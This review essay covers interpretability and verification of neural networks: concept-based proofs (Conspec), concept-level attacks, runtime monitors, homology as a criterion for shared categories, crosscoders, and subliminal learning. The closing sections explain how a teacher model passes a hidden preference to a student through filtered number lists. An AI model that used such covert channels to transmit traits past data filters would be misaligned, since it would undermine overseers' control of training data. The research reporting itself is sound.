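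They also report that when a model's program was correct but another of its answers was wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21.1 percent of the time. They take this as direct evidence of something like potemkin understanding. But a fully correct program has to disagree with a wrong answer, so the figure was almost certain to be low. It would be more relevant to measure how often a model with a correct program gives wrong answers at all.

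*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but were consistently right on an average of only 85.8 percent of groups. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score, 92.4 percent, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

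Four independent answers that are each right 97 percent of the time will all be right 89 percent of the time, so occasional lapses could explain most of this drop. The exam also overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and a model that miscounts mugs may still have the category "mug".

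### The assumption of shared misunderstandings

Lapses make a model look as if it lacks a category it has. A greater danger for anyone relying on a test designed for people is that a model misunderstands a category in a non-human way and so appears to have a category it lacks. Shared descent might be a reason to expect people to misunderstand in similar ways, but that reason doesn't obviously apply to language models.

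Some evidence suggests that models share human misreadings. The invalid grids in *PotARCin*'s classification task included both human mistakes and artificial ones. On the 50 new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47 percent of the human mistakes and almost none of the artificial ones. The other four models also accepted human mistakes most often. Models may well have learned some human misreadings from the human text they were trained on. But Beger and colleagues point out that human mistakes can also be subtle, which would make them hard for anyone to detect. Some of the mistakes counted as human were also invented by the puzzles' designers.

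Different models may also fail on the same items. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models failed the same 16.0 percent of items in all three runs, including 61.8 percent of the counting items. These failures are unlikely to be random lapses. If two models make the same mistake, using one to check the other would not catch it, although the models in this test may have given different wrong answers.

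Even without assuming shared misunderstandings, a tester can draw a statistical conclusion. If a model correctly classifies 300 randomly chosen poems, the tester can be 95 percent confident that its error rate on poems from the same source is below about 1 percent. This bound doesn't apply to poems from elsewhere, and it allows for rare mistakes. If only one poem in 10,000 is a three-line poem about cherry blossom that isn't a haiku, a sample of 300 has only about a 3 percent chance of revealing that the model mistakes such poems for haiku.

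## Proving properties stated in terms of concepts

A proof can rule out rare mistakes that tests on sampled inputs might miss, because it covers every input in a stated set. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out the usual form of the problem, in which an engineer writes one condition on the input and another that describes an unsafe output, and a program determines whether any input that meets the first condition produces an output that meets the second. The program can give an exact answer if the conditions and the network are piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, but in practice it often computes approximate bounds to save time.

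Proving such properties works well when the network's inputs have a meaning. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding collisions, using five measurements such as distance and relative speed. Its engineers could specify that it must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But a truck classifier's inputs are pixel values, and nobody knows how to write "there are wheels in this picture" as a condition on pixels. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, remarks that if we could write down when a picture shows a dog, we probably wouldn't need a network. Most proofs about image classifiers therefore concern robustness, meaning that small changes to the pixels don't change the answer, and a classifier could be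 robust even if it called every bus a truck.

### A specification language for concepts

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, proposed a language, Conspec, in which engineers can state properties in terms of concepts. It has two basic statements. The strength predicate "wheels > ears" is true of an image if wheels are more strongly present in it than ears. The prediction predicate "predict(truck)" is true if "truck" gets the classifier's highest score. Engineers can combine these with "not", "and" and "or", which is enough to write an implication:

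predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears

Suppose a property states that wheels are stronger than ears in every image the classifier calls a truck. A single image that it calls a truck but where ears are at least as strong as wheels would make this false. Implications can also go from concepts to classes, for example "if the image has wheels and metal but no ears, the answer is truck or car". In Conspec, an image has a concept if that concept is stronger than every other concept on a list. Taken literally, this would prevent any image from having both wheels and metal, because each would have to be stronger than the other. In practice, the list therefore includes only concepts that are irrelevant to the image.

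The strengths come from a concept representation map, *rep*, which assigns each concept a number for each image. A classifier f satisfies a specification e over a set of inputs B if e is true for every input in B:

(f, rep, B) ⊨ e

A different map or a different set of inputs can change the verdict even if the classifier stays the same.

### The concept map and the affine map

Concept activation vectors could supply the strengths, but they require labelled images for each concept. Mangal and colleagues instead use CLIP, a model trained to give an image and its caption vectors that point in similar directions. For "metallic", they put the word into dozens of captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", and average the captions' vectors. The average, q, represents the concept. The concept's strength in an image is the cosine similarity between q and CLIP's vector for that image.

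These strengths describe CLIP's representation of the image, not the classifier's, and a proof that used them would have to cover both networks. Mangal and colleagues therefore learn an affine map from the classifier's activation w to CLIP's space:

z = Mw + d

The matrix M and the constant vector d are chosen to bring z as close as possible to CLIP's own image vector, on average over the training images. The strength of a concept is the cosine similarity between z and q.

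The proof can ignore the encoder, which makes up most of the classifier and turns an image into activations w. It only needs to check the head, which turns w into class scores. Both the class scores and the concept strengths depend on the image only through w, so checking the classifier on a set of images is equivalent to checking the head on their activations.

The head in their study is a single linear layer, so with ten classes "predict(truck)" amounts to nine linear inequalities, one for each rival class. The cosine similarity isn't linear, because it divides by the length of z, but both sides of "wheels > ears" divide by the same length, so it cancels. If each q has length 1, the predicate becomes

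q_wheels · (Mw + d) > q_ears · (Mw + d)

which is linear in w. A solver then looks for an activation that the head classifies as "truck" but that violates this inequality. If there is none in the chosen region, the property is proved. Each search took a few seconds at most.

### A proof in two dimensions

Suppose w has only two entries, which serve directly as the strengths: w1 for wheels and w2 for ears. The head gives "truck" a score of 2w1 − w2 and "cat" a score of w2. The classifier answers "truck" only if

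2w1 − w2 > w2

which simplifies to w1 > w2. Wheels are therefore stronger than ears whenever the answer is "truck", at every point in the plane.

If the truck score is 2w1 instead, the property fails. When wheels are 0.6 and ears are 0.9, "truck" scores 1.2 and "cat" scores 0.9, so the answer is "truck" even though ears are stronger than wheels.

The property may still hold in a smaller region, but the region has to be chosen carefully. Suppose two truck photographs have the activations (0.6, 0.3) and (1.2, 0.9), so wheels are stronger than ears in both. The smallest box around them runs from 0.6 to 1.2 for wheels and from 0.3 to 0.9 for ears, so it has the counterexample (0.6, 0.9) as a corner. This corner combines the wheel activation of the first photograph with the ear activation of the second, and possibly no real photograph has both.

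### Results for ResNet18

Mangal and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet18 classifier and RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with labels for 18 attributes such as wheels and ears. The classifier was right on 96.73 percent of test images. The affine map accounted for about 79 percent of the variation in CLIP's image vectors on the test data (R² = 0.786).

An attribute counted as relevant to a class if it appeared in more than 70 percent of the class's training images. Pairing each of the six relevant attributes for trucks with each of the twelve irrelevant ones gives 72 predicates, such as "wheels > wings". The ten classes together give 522 predicates. Proofs were attempted only for the predicates that held on more than 95 percent of the relevant training images.

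They bounded the region of activations in three ways:

- a box around all images that the classifier assigns to the class
- a box around only the images that it assigns to the class correctly
- several smaller boxes, each around images that share a pattern of neuron activity (11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars)

The solver also measured the worst violation in each region, meaning the largest amount by which the irrelevant concept exceeded the relevant one. For trucks and cars, the classes whose results the paper presents, the second kind of box had smaller violations than the first for every property, and the smaller boxes generally had even smaller violations. In the large truck boxes, "rectangular > patterned" had the smallest violation, while "wheels > colored-eyes" had a large one. The size of the worst violation doesn't show how often violations occur, though Mangal and colleagues take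 a small one to mean that the property is likely to hold.

They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions. Different small boxes satisfied different sets of properties. Every property held in two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes, but each of these boxes contained only one activation, so the proof covers no more than a test on one image would.

They also used CLIP itself as the classifier, with boxes centred on the average image vector of each class. The solver found counterexamples to every property they tried, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation from the average in each dimension. The worst violation grew from around 0.3 in these boxes to about 6 in boxes eight times as wide. Violations can exceed 2, the largest possible difference between two cosine similarities, because cancelling the length of z makes the violation grow with that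 length. These numbers therefore don't directly measure how far apart the concepts are.

Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to unrealistic activations in the boxes, like the corner in the two-dimensional example. Other violations may occur on real images. A property that holds on 96 percent of truck photographs fails on the other 4 percent, so it cannot be proved over a box that contains their activations.

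### What the guarantee depends on

A proof stated in terms of concepts is only as reliable as the concept map. If the vector for "wheels" actually represents "round dark things", the solver will prove a property of round dark things. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same limitation for any guarantee whose specification includes a neural network.

Mangal and colleagues validated the map statistically by checking how often photographs of each class satisfied the predicates for that class. With CLIP alone, the rates for trucks were high except for predicates involving "text". The rates were similar with ResNet18's activations and the affine map, but this second check is partly circular. If truck photographs often violate "wheels > ears", either the map or the classifier could be wrong, and dropping the predicate would hide an error in the classifier.

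The two spaces also don't match exactly. ResNet18 classified one photograph of a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly, but it classified ResNet18's activation, after the affine map, as a ship. Here the mismatch is useful because it suggests that the activation already resembled that of a ship. In general, though, a difference between the mapped vector and CLIP's own vector could come from either the classifier or the map.

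A more serious problem is that the property could hold even if the classifier had no separate representation of wheels. Suppose the encoder recorded only the class of each image. The best affine map would then send every truck activation to the average CLIP vector for truck photographs. That average is probably closer to "wheels" than to "ears", because trucks have wheels, so the solver would prove the property. Real encoders may come fairly close to this, since activations tend to gather around their class averages late in training. Mangal and colleagues describe such properties as formal explanations and say that they can show whether the model predicts "truck" for the "right" reasons, but the proof doesn't establish that. RIVAL10 marks where each attribute appears in an image, so someone could test for a separate representation by covering the wheels and checking whether the measured strength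 of "wheels" falls.

*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines two kinds of explanation that come closer to the ordinary meaning of a reason. One is a minimal set of concepts that guarantees the prediction as long as they stay unchanged. The other is a minimal set whose change is enough to alter the prediction. The computation needed to check such a set grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Eighteen concepts that are each present or absent give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations.

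Cordeiro and colleagues note that the set of inputs a network will meet in use usually has no precise mathematical definition either, so engineers approximate it with small regions around the training examples. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead specifies a variation with two text prompts, such as "a truck by day" and "a truck at night", and analyses the plane that their vectors span. A plane is much easier to cover than a 512-dimensional box, but the guarantee depends on whether the text vectors correctly represent the change from day to night.

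### Searching for violations

Finding a single violation is often easier than proving that none exists. In an adversarial attack, a program makes small changes to an image until the classifier gives a wrong answer. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed attacking a rule instead, such as

red and octagonal ⟹ stop sign

They would use linear probes, which can sit in different layers, to read "red" and "octagonal" from the network. They object that CLIP's vectors may not separate similar shapes, such as circles and octagons. They also object that Mangal and colleagues' method is limited to a single layer, although simple visual concepts may be clearer in earlier layers.

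Dankworth and Schwalbe guide the search with fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a truth value between 0 and 1. In one version, "a and b" has the smaller of the two values, and "if a then b" has the larger of 1 − a and b. Take the rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign", and suppose the network gives an image 0.9 for red, 0.8 for octagonal and 0.95 for stop sign. The "if" part is then 0.8, and the whole rule is 0.95. If the attack lowers only "stop sign", to 0.3, the rule falls to 0.3. If it also lowers "octagonal" to 0.1, the rule rises to 0.9, because a sign that isn't octagonal doesn't have to be a stop sign. The attack therefore has to change the answer while preserving the concepts that should lead to it. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that such attacks can produce only a subset of the wrong answers that an ordinary attack can produce.

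The rule "not octagonal ⟹ not stop sign" can expose a different fault, in which the network still classifies the image as a stop sign but its octagon probe no longer detects an octagon. In an ordinary attack, this would count as a failed attempt because the classification is still correct.

The 2025 paper contained no experiments. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks improve after retraining on images that violate the rules, in a later paper with the same main title, *Attack logics, not outputs*. In one test, they pasted a small coloured rectangle that depended on the class into each traffic-sign image, so that networks could learn the rectangle instead of the sign. A vision transformer trained this way had an F1 score of only 0.132 on the original data. Retraining on rule violations raised the score to 0.939, compared with 0.926 for ordinary attacks and 0.925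 for images altered to follow the rules better. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from retraining on altered images of any kind. On the standard traffic-sign data, the transformer retrained on rule violations was also less robust to ordinary attacks than the one retrained on those attacks, scoring 0.689 against 0.866.

They also extended the method to Qwen-3.5, a language model they trained to recognise vulnerable code. Probes read five memory-safety concepts from its activations, and the rule was roughly that a memory operation without a proper check makes the code vulnerable. Retraining on rule violations changed the F1 score from 0.569 to 0.587. The standard deviation across five runs was about 0.04, so this isn't clear evidence of an improvement. Ordinary adversarial retraining, however, lowered the score to 0.423.

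A network can satisfy a rule without using it. For example, if the octagon probe never responds, "red and octagonal ⟹ stop sign" is true of every image. Dankworth and colleagues found that high compliance could coincide with reliance on the coloured rectangles, so they didn't use compliance as their main measure. The problem affects proofs too, because a classifier that never answers "truck" satisfies "predict(truck) ⟹ wheels > ears" for every input. Anyone who reports that a rule holds should also report how often its left side is true.

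### Checks while a system runs

Mangal and colleagues suggested checking specifications on each input as it arrives. This gives no guarantee about future inputs, but it avoids having to define in advance which inputs are realistic.

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, tried this with the same classifier, dataset and kind of affine map. For each image, they recorded which of 324 strength predicates were true and compared the result with patterns typical of correct and faulty behaviour. The method flagged 67.8 percent of images altered by one standard attack and correctly passed 79.2 percent of unaltered images. It flagged only 9.7 percent of images altered by a gentler attack, but that attack rarely changed the classifier's answer.

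The results for ordinary mistakes are hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues report detection rates of 50 to 100 percent for individual classes, but only 16.3 percent overall. An overall rate can't be lower than the rate in every class, so the figures must come from different calculations or contain an error. The test also included only about 40 misclassified images, roughly four per class.

They also used the affine map to locate faults. If CLIP gives the right class when it receives the classifier's mapped activation, the activation probably contained enough information, so they attribute the mistake to the head. Otherwise they attribute it to the encoder. Of 145 mistakes on images that CLIP classified correctly, they attributed 84 to the head and 61 to the encoder. To test the method, they randomised some weights throughout the encoder, and the method correctly attributed 4,271 mistakes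 to the encoder and only 405 to the head. But when they damaged just one block of the encoder, the method attributed 3,064 mistakes to the head and 1,183 to the encoder. They also conclude that ResNet18 has trouble identifying text on trucks. Mangal and colleagues found the same weakness with CLIP alone, so the fault may lie in CLIP's vector for "text".

Reference images can replace captions. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count a concept as present if the activation for the current camera image is close enough to that of a reference image. They combine these statements using "always", "eventually" and "until", so an engineer can require a robot to hold an object until it reaches a box. In one example, the robot must never grasp the object, so the distance from the reference images of an ungrasped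 object had to stay within a threshold of 0.409. The distances at four successive steps were 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the monitor raised an alert at the fourth, when the robot grasped the object.

They offer a statistical way to choose the threshold. For each of n labelled demonstrations, they find the largest distance at which the concept was still present. They sort these distances from smallest to largest and use the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 demonstrations and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest. With a probability of at least 90 percent, the monitor will then recognise every appearance of the concept in a new demonstration from the same source. The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. In a simulated driving task, the monitor caught 93 percent of true cases with this threshold, compared with 83 percent with a threshold chosen for the best F1 score.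 The share of its detections that were correct was lower, at 79 percent compared with 87 percent.

On five recordings of real robots, the monitor had an average F1 score of 0.813, against 0.390 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model that answered questions about the same images. A stronger model would be a harder comparison. The monitor got the order of events right in four of the five recordings. In the fifth, different phases of the task produced overlapping activations, so the monitor couldn't reliably tell them apart by their distance to a reference image.

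## Common descent as a criterion for having the same category

The methods so far test whether one system has a specified category. They don't determine when two systems count as having the same category. Biologists face a similar question about body parts and usually answer it by looking at descent.

### Homology and analogy

A human arm and a bat's wing look different and do different jobs, but they contain similar bones in similar positions, and both descend from the forelimb of a common ancestor. Biologists count them as the same part and call this relation homology. A dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin are both streamlined for swimming, but they evolved this likeness separately under similar demands, so biologists call it an analogy. Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*, use these examples to show that biologists classify parts by structure and ancestry,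 and generally not by function.

Whether two parts are homologous can depend on how they are described. Bat wings and bird wings are homologous as forelimbs but analogous as wings, because their last common ancestor had forelimbs but could not fly. This also complicates the shark example. If the fin is one of the shark's paired side fins, it is homologous to the flipper as a paired appendage, even though the streamlined shape evolved twice.

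On the standard view, homologous parts trace back through an unbroken line of ancestors that all had the part. Krickel and Goddu describe several problems with this view. Animals don't pass limbs on to their offspring, since every embryo grows its own. An animal's front and hind legs seem to be versions of the same part, though neither descends from the other. Biologists can rarely observe ancestry, so they infer it from fossils, anatomy and genes.

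DiFrisco, Wagner and Love therefore add a developmental condition, which Krickel and Goddu adopt. A part's identity depends partly on the mechanism that builds it, called its character identity mechanism. This mechanism determines which part grows, while other mechanisms determine its details. For example, the gene Ultrabithorax belongs to the mechanism for insect hindwings. When experimenters switch the gene off, a forewing grows in the hindwing's place.

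They picture such a mechanism as the knot of a bowtie. Many different processes can feed into it and many different shapes can come out, but every route passes through the knot, and it has no backup. For vertebrate limbs, the knot is a set of signalling centres in the embryo's limb bud. An animal in which these centres fail doesn't grow the limb and probably leaves no offspring, so natural selection tends to preserve the mechanism while arms, wings and flippers diverge.

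### Cognitive categories drawn by homology

Krickel and Goddu want scientists to classify cognitive capacities by common descent. The usual list, which includes attention, memory and emotion, still largely follows one that William James drew up in 1890, and they consider it too ill-defined to support good predictions. Since cognition evolved, they argue, two capacities should count as the same only if they are homologous. This criterion is difficult to apply to memory, which people define by what it does, because homology concerns structure.

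They reject two earlier solutions. The first requires two systems to do the same job and have a common ancestor. But any two organisms share an ancestor if one goes back far enough, so the criterion must also require that the ancestor had a version of the capacity. The second identifies a capacity with whatever a homologous brain region contributes. But homologous regions can change what they do. Barn owls and chickens share a region that compares the arrival times of sounds at the two ears, and small structural differences make the owl's version more accurate. A description broad enough to cover everything a region does, such as "detects relevance", also fits much of the rest of the brain.

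One proposal is that two capacities are the same if and only if the same developmental mechanism produces them. For cognition, that mechanism includes learning and the animal's surroundings. Children and young songbirds both need to hear adults and to practise, so researchers would have to compare how grammar and birdsong develop to find out whether they draw on the same capacity.

Krickel and Goddu's main example is episodic memory, the memory of particular events. People, monkeys and rodents all seem unable to remember the start of their lives, and their young cannot at first move around by themselves. According to one hypothesis, moving around tunes cells in the hippocampus that represent places, and memory for events depends on that tuning. Krickel and Goddu admit that the tuning is probably not enough to produce episodic memory and that it probably serves other capacities too. Its role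 in other capacities is a serious problem, because a mechanism that several capacities share cannot be used to distinguish them.

The chapter is about organisms and broad capacities, so applying it to a network's "truck" category is an inference. The inference is easier to defend on the ability view of concepts, which treats "truck" as a capacity to tell trucks from other things. Suppose two engineers each fine-tune a copy of the same truck classifier, training it further on new data. Both copies inherit "truck" from the parent, so the two categories are homologous. If the engineers had instead started from the same random weights, the networks would still share an ancestor, but that ancestor could not recognise trucks, so their categories would not be homologous on the standard view.

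The developmental account is harder to apply to two networks that engineers trained separately with the same recipe. The same kind of process arguably produced both categories, but DiFrisco and colleagues expect the mechanism itself to be traceable by descent and to have no backup. A network can learn "truck" from wheels, cargo beds or roads, so learning the category may not depend on any single mechanism.

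### Content that depends on selection

Some philosophers also hold that what a state is about depends partly on its history. In Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory, a state's content depends on its proper function, which is what states of that kind were selected to do. This theory is one answer to the disjunction problem.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate this kind of theory with toads. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with this state caught more flies. On one version of the theory, the state represents small, dark, moving things. Millikan puts more weight on how the rest of the animal uses the state, which suggests that it represents food. If an experimenter rolls a dark pellet past the toad, the toad makes a mistake if the state represents food, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things. So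 even with a complete history of selection, people can disagree about what the state represents.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives functions to a network's weights in much the same way that natural selection gives functions to biological traits. A configuration of weights persists if it reduces prediction error, as a trait persists if it increases fitness. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while a training algorithm calculates which changes will reduce the error, because both processes define a goal and a normal way of pursuing it.

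The argument is more convincing for a whole network than for a single feature. Some biological features are probably side effects. Krickel and Goddu mention the human chin, which may have had its own advantage or may have appeared only as the dental arch became shorter. A "truck" direction could also be a by-product that never reduced the training error. To test this, an engineer could remove the direction and measure the error on the training data, although backup components might hide its contribution.

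Training selects a language model for predicting the next word, not for representing the world, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world can help it predict. For example, a model that has to continue a physics textbook would probably do better if it represented some physics.

### Swampman

In Donald Davidson's 1987 counterexample, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. The duplicate, Swampman, has the same internal organisation as the person and would behave in the same way, but he has no history, so nothing selected his states for any function. On Millikan's theory, his thoughts are about nothing, which is hard to accept when he asks for a glass of water and drinks it.

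The equivalent for a network would be a file of random numbers that happened to match the weights of a trained truck classifier. An ordinary copy of the classifier differs from this accidental duplicate because its weights come from weights that training selected. On a strict selection theory, only the ordinary copy has a state that means "truck", even though every probe, intervention and question would give the same result for both. If the theory is right, a verifier can't establish what a network's states are about by examining the network alone, and also needs its training records.

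Nicholas Shea replies that the history can be short. He accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but argues that they can acquire it as Swampman learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. Landau and Keren apply this to language models, whose functions could come from learning and design without an evolutionary past. This works well for trained networks, since training is such a history, but it doesn't apply to the accidental duplicate until someone trains it or it otherwise builds up a record of successful use.

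Cappelen and Dever start from the related idea that the output of their imaginary bank's credit network can express "high risk" because of its causal history. They use function separately, to explain what makes the output an assertion about the applicant.

These theories make descent less important than it is in biology. Two networks without a common ancestor can have states with the same content if training selected both for the same job, and a fine-tuned copy can lose the content if further training gives the state a new job. In Baker and colleagues' example of how usefulness depends on the task, the texture of a maze's walls doesn't help a rat looking for food but becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out. A state that registers texture could therefore gain a function without changing.

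### Kinds defined by shared properties

A competing view is that things belong to the same kind because of the properties they have now. An atom with 79 protons is gold whether it formed in a collision of stars or in a particle accelerator. Few kinds outside physics and chemistry have such a neat definition, so Richard Boyd proposed that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. No single property is necessary, and borderline cases are normal. Such a kind is useful because anyone who observes some of the properties can predict others.

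For "truck" in a network, the cluster could include which photographs activate it, which categories it resembles, and how the output changes when an experimenter removes it. Two networks that agreed on all of these would have the same category, whatever their origins. Landau and Keren object to one part of this, since similar internal structure alone doesn't determine what the states are about. The views differ most clearly on four cases:

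| Compared with a trained truck classifier | Descent | Selected function | Shared properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy that sorts in the same way | same | same, if the job is unchanged | same |
| Separately trained network that sorts in the same way | different | same, if trained for the same job | same |
| Accidental duplicate of the weights | different | none at first | same |
| Fine-tuned copy rewarded for including buses | same, but modified | different | different |

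The last column matters most to an engineer who wants to know whether a detector built for one model will work on another. Descent helps predict a different kind of likeness. Analogous organs tend to share what their job requires, while homologous organs also share features it doesn't require. Human and fish eyes both have a blind spot because of how the retina is wired, but octopus eyes, which evolved separately, do not. If the same is true of networks, models with a common ancestor should share arbitrary internal details as well as useful ones.

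### Why a fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's coordinates

Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. Networks that start from different random weights therefore need not represent "truck" on the same neurons or along the same direction. A fine-tuned network, however, starts from its parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so each neuron still does roughly what it did in the parent.

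Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a common way of fine-tuning that makes the limits of the change explicit. It keeps a layer's weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α sets the size of the correction, B has r columns and A has r rows. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and r = 8, the engineer trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Given the same input, the matrix's output can change only along combinations of the eight columns of B. A "truck" direction at right angles to all eight therefore gives the same reading as before. In the full network, the reading may still change, because changes to earlier layers also alter the input.

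### Crosscoders

Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each model is a poor way to look for changed categories, because dictionaries differ between training runs even on the same activations, so a mismatch may have nothing to do with the models. An analyst could instead apply the parent's dictionary to the copy and check how well it reconstructs the activations. A large increase in error would show that something had changed, but a small increase would be weaker evidence that the categories had stayed the same. A dictionary can reconstruct well with the wrong features, and the parent's dictionary has no feature for a category that the copy has just learned.

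A crosscoder is a single sparse autoencoder for both models. For each input, it takes the parent's activation p and the copy's activation q, computes one list of feature strengths z, and rebuilds both activations:

z = ReLU(Ep + E′q + b)

p̂ = z1d1 + ... + zmdm + c

q̂ = z1d′1 + ... + zmd′m + c′

Each feature has one strength, zi, but two directions, di in the parent and d′i in the copy. In the simplest version, training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of zi(|di| + |d′i|). The lengths of the directions indicate which models have the feature. If they are 0.9 in the parent and 1.1 in the copy, both models have it. If they are 0.02 and 1.1, fine-tuning has probably added it. The cosine similarity between di and d′i shows whether an inherited direction has rotated.

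The penalty can make an inherited category look new. Suppose the parent contains "truck" at strength 0.04 and the copy contains it at strength 2, with λ = 0.1. As in an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the loss is lowest when each contribution shrinks by λ/2 = 0.05. The parent's contribution falls to zero, so "truck" appears to exist only in the copy. The penalty is also the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones, because z(|d| + |d′|) = z|d| + z|d′|. Training can therefore split an inherited category into a "parent" feature and a "copy" feature. Limiting the number of active features, as BatchTopK does, avoids the shrinkage and favours the shared feature, because it counts as one active feature instead of two.

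The crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both models, so it cannot directly show that the copy's "truck" now includes buses. The change would have to appear as an extra feature for buses or as a larger reconstruction error. An analyst who suspects such a change should compare the two models on labelled photographs of buses.

### Subliminal learning

The most surprising evidence of shared internal details comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They found that a language model can pass on a preference through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure on open models:

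1. They told a "teacher" model that it loves a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000.
3. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on these answers without showing it the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 different questions about its preferences, 100 times each.

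One test used Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With Qwen's default system prompt, the share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from a baseline of 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent at the best LoRA rank. The share reached 97.9 percent with a system prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT.

The numbers changed how strongly the student favours wolves, a category it already had. The experiment is relevant to common descent because teacher and student have the same accidental links between wolves and certain numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the result from preferences to an ability. In that paper, a teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters, while a control student stayed at the original model's 26.6 percent.

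Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models with the same initial weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it as showing that, under suitable conditions, learning from the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. The core of the argument is short. Suppose a small training step changes the teacher's weights by a. Its output on some input then changes by about Ja, where J lists how fast each output changes with each weight. The student starts from the same weights, so it has the same J. If it takes one small step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's output, its weights change by

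b = ηJᵀJa

where η is a positive number that sets the step size. It follows that

a·b = η|Ja|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. If the teacher's step was in the direction that most steeply increases a preference for wolves, the student's step also increases that preference or, to a first approximation, leaves it unchanged.

For example, take a model with two weights and one output, with J = (1, 2), a = (0.1, 0) and η = 0.2. The teacher's step a raises its output by 0.1. The student's step is then b = (0.02, 0.04), which also raises its output by 0.1, and a·b = 0.002. The student has moved in the same direction as the teacher on the first weight, although it was trained only on the teacher's output. A student with different initial weights might have J = (−1, 2). It would raise its output by 0.1 with the step (−0.02, 0.04), which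 gives a·b = −0.002, so it would move in the opposite direction from the teacher on the first weight.

The theorem covers small steps and doesn't establish how large the effect is. It also gives a sufficient condition, so it leaves open whether models with different initial weights can influence each other.

### Directions that carry over

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that one direction in activation space accounts for most of the effect. They measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how fine-tuning shifted the student's. The two shifts became closely aligned during training, while the cosine similarity for control students stayed around 0.1. Adding the student's direction to the original model's activations substantially increased the preference for that animal,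 so a direction found in a fine-tuned copy can also steer its parent. Resetting the student's activations along that direction to the original model's values removed more than half of the trait-aligned behaviour.

Whole activations also transfer between a model and its fine-tuned copy. Nief and colleagues copied activations from a fine-tuned Qwen model into the original, which then showed the preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) replaced the original model with a student as the text encoder of an image generator. The generator then drew the student's favourite animal more often, but there was no such effect for colours or styles. These experiments used fairly light fine-tuning, and a copy trained much more could differ further from its parent.

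Blank and colleagues also compared models from different families, testing whether a model's own direction for a trait helps it predict text from another model with that trait. It did in every case for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, which are from the same family. Between families, OLMo's directions made Qwen's number lists harder to predict. They never added one model's direction to the other, so the experiment tests whether the models leave similar traces in their text, and only indirectly whether the directions are interchangeable.

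### Transfer between unrelated models

Tang and colleagues show that subliminal learning can occur between models of different lineages, so it can't serve as a test of common descent. They trained students on filtered number lists from teachers that shared initial weights, training data, both or neither with the students. The table gives the percentage of students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student, and the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

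| Teacher and student | Pythia: share | Pythia: gain | OLMo: share | OLMo: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different data | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same data | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, "different data" means the same texts in a different order, and for OLMo it means a different set of texts. Every row shows more transfer than chance, so transfer requires neither shared initial weights nor shared data. But transfer is far stronger between copies of the same trained model. In OLMo, sharing only the initial weights gave no advantage over sharing nothing. This fits the earlier point about random ancestors, since pretraining has to create the categories and their accidental links before a copy can inherit them.

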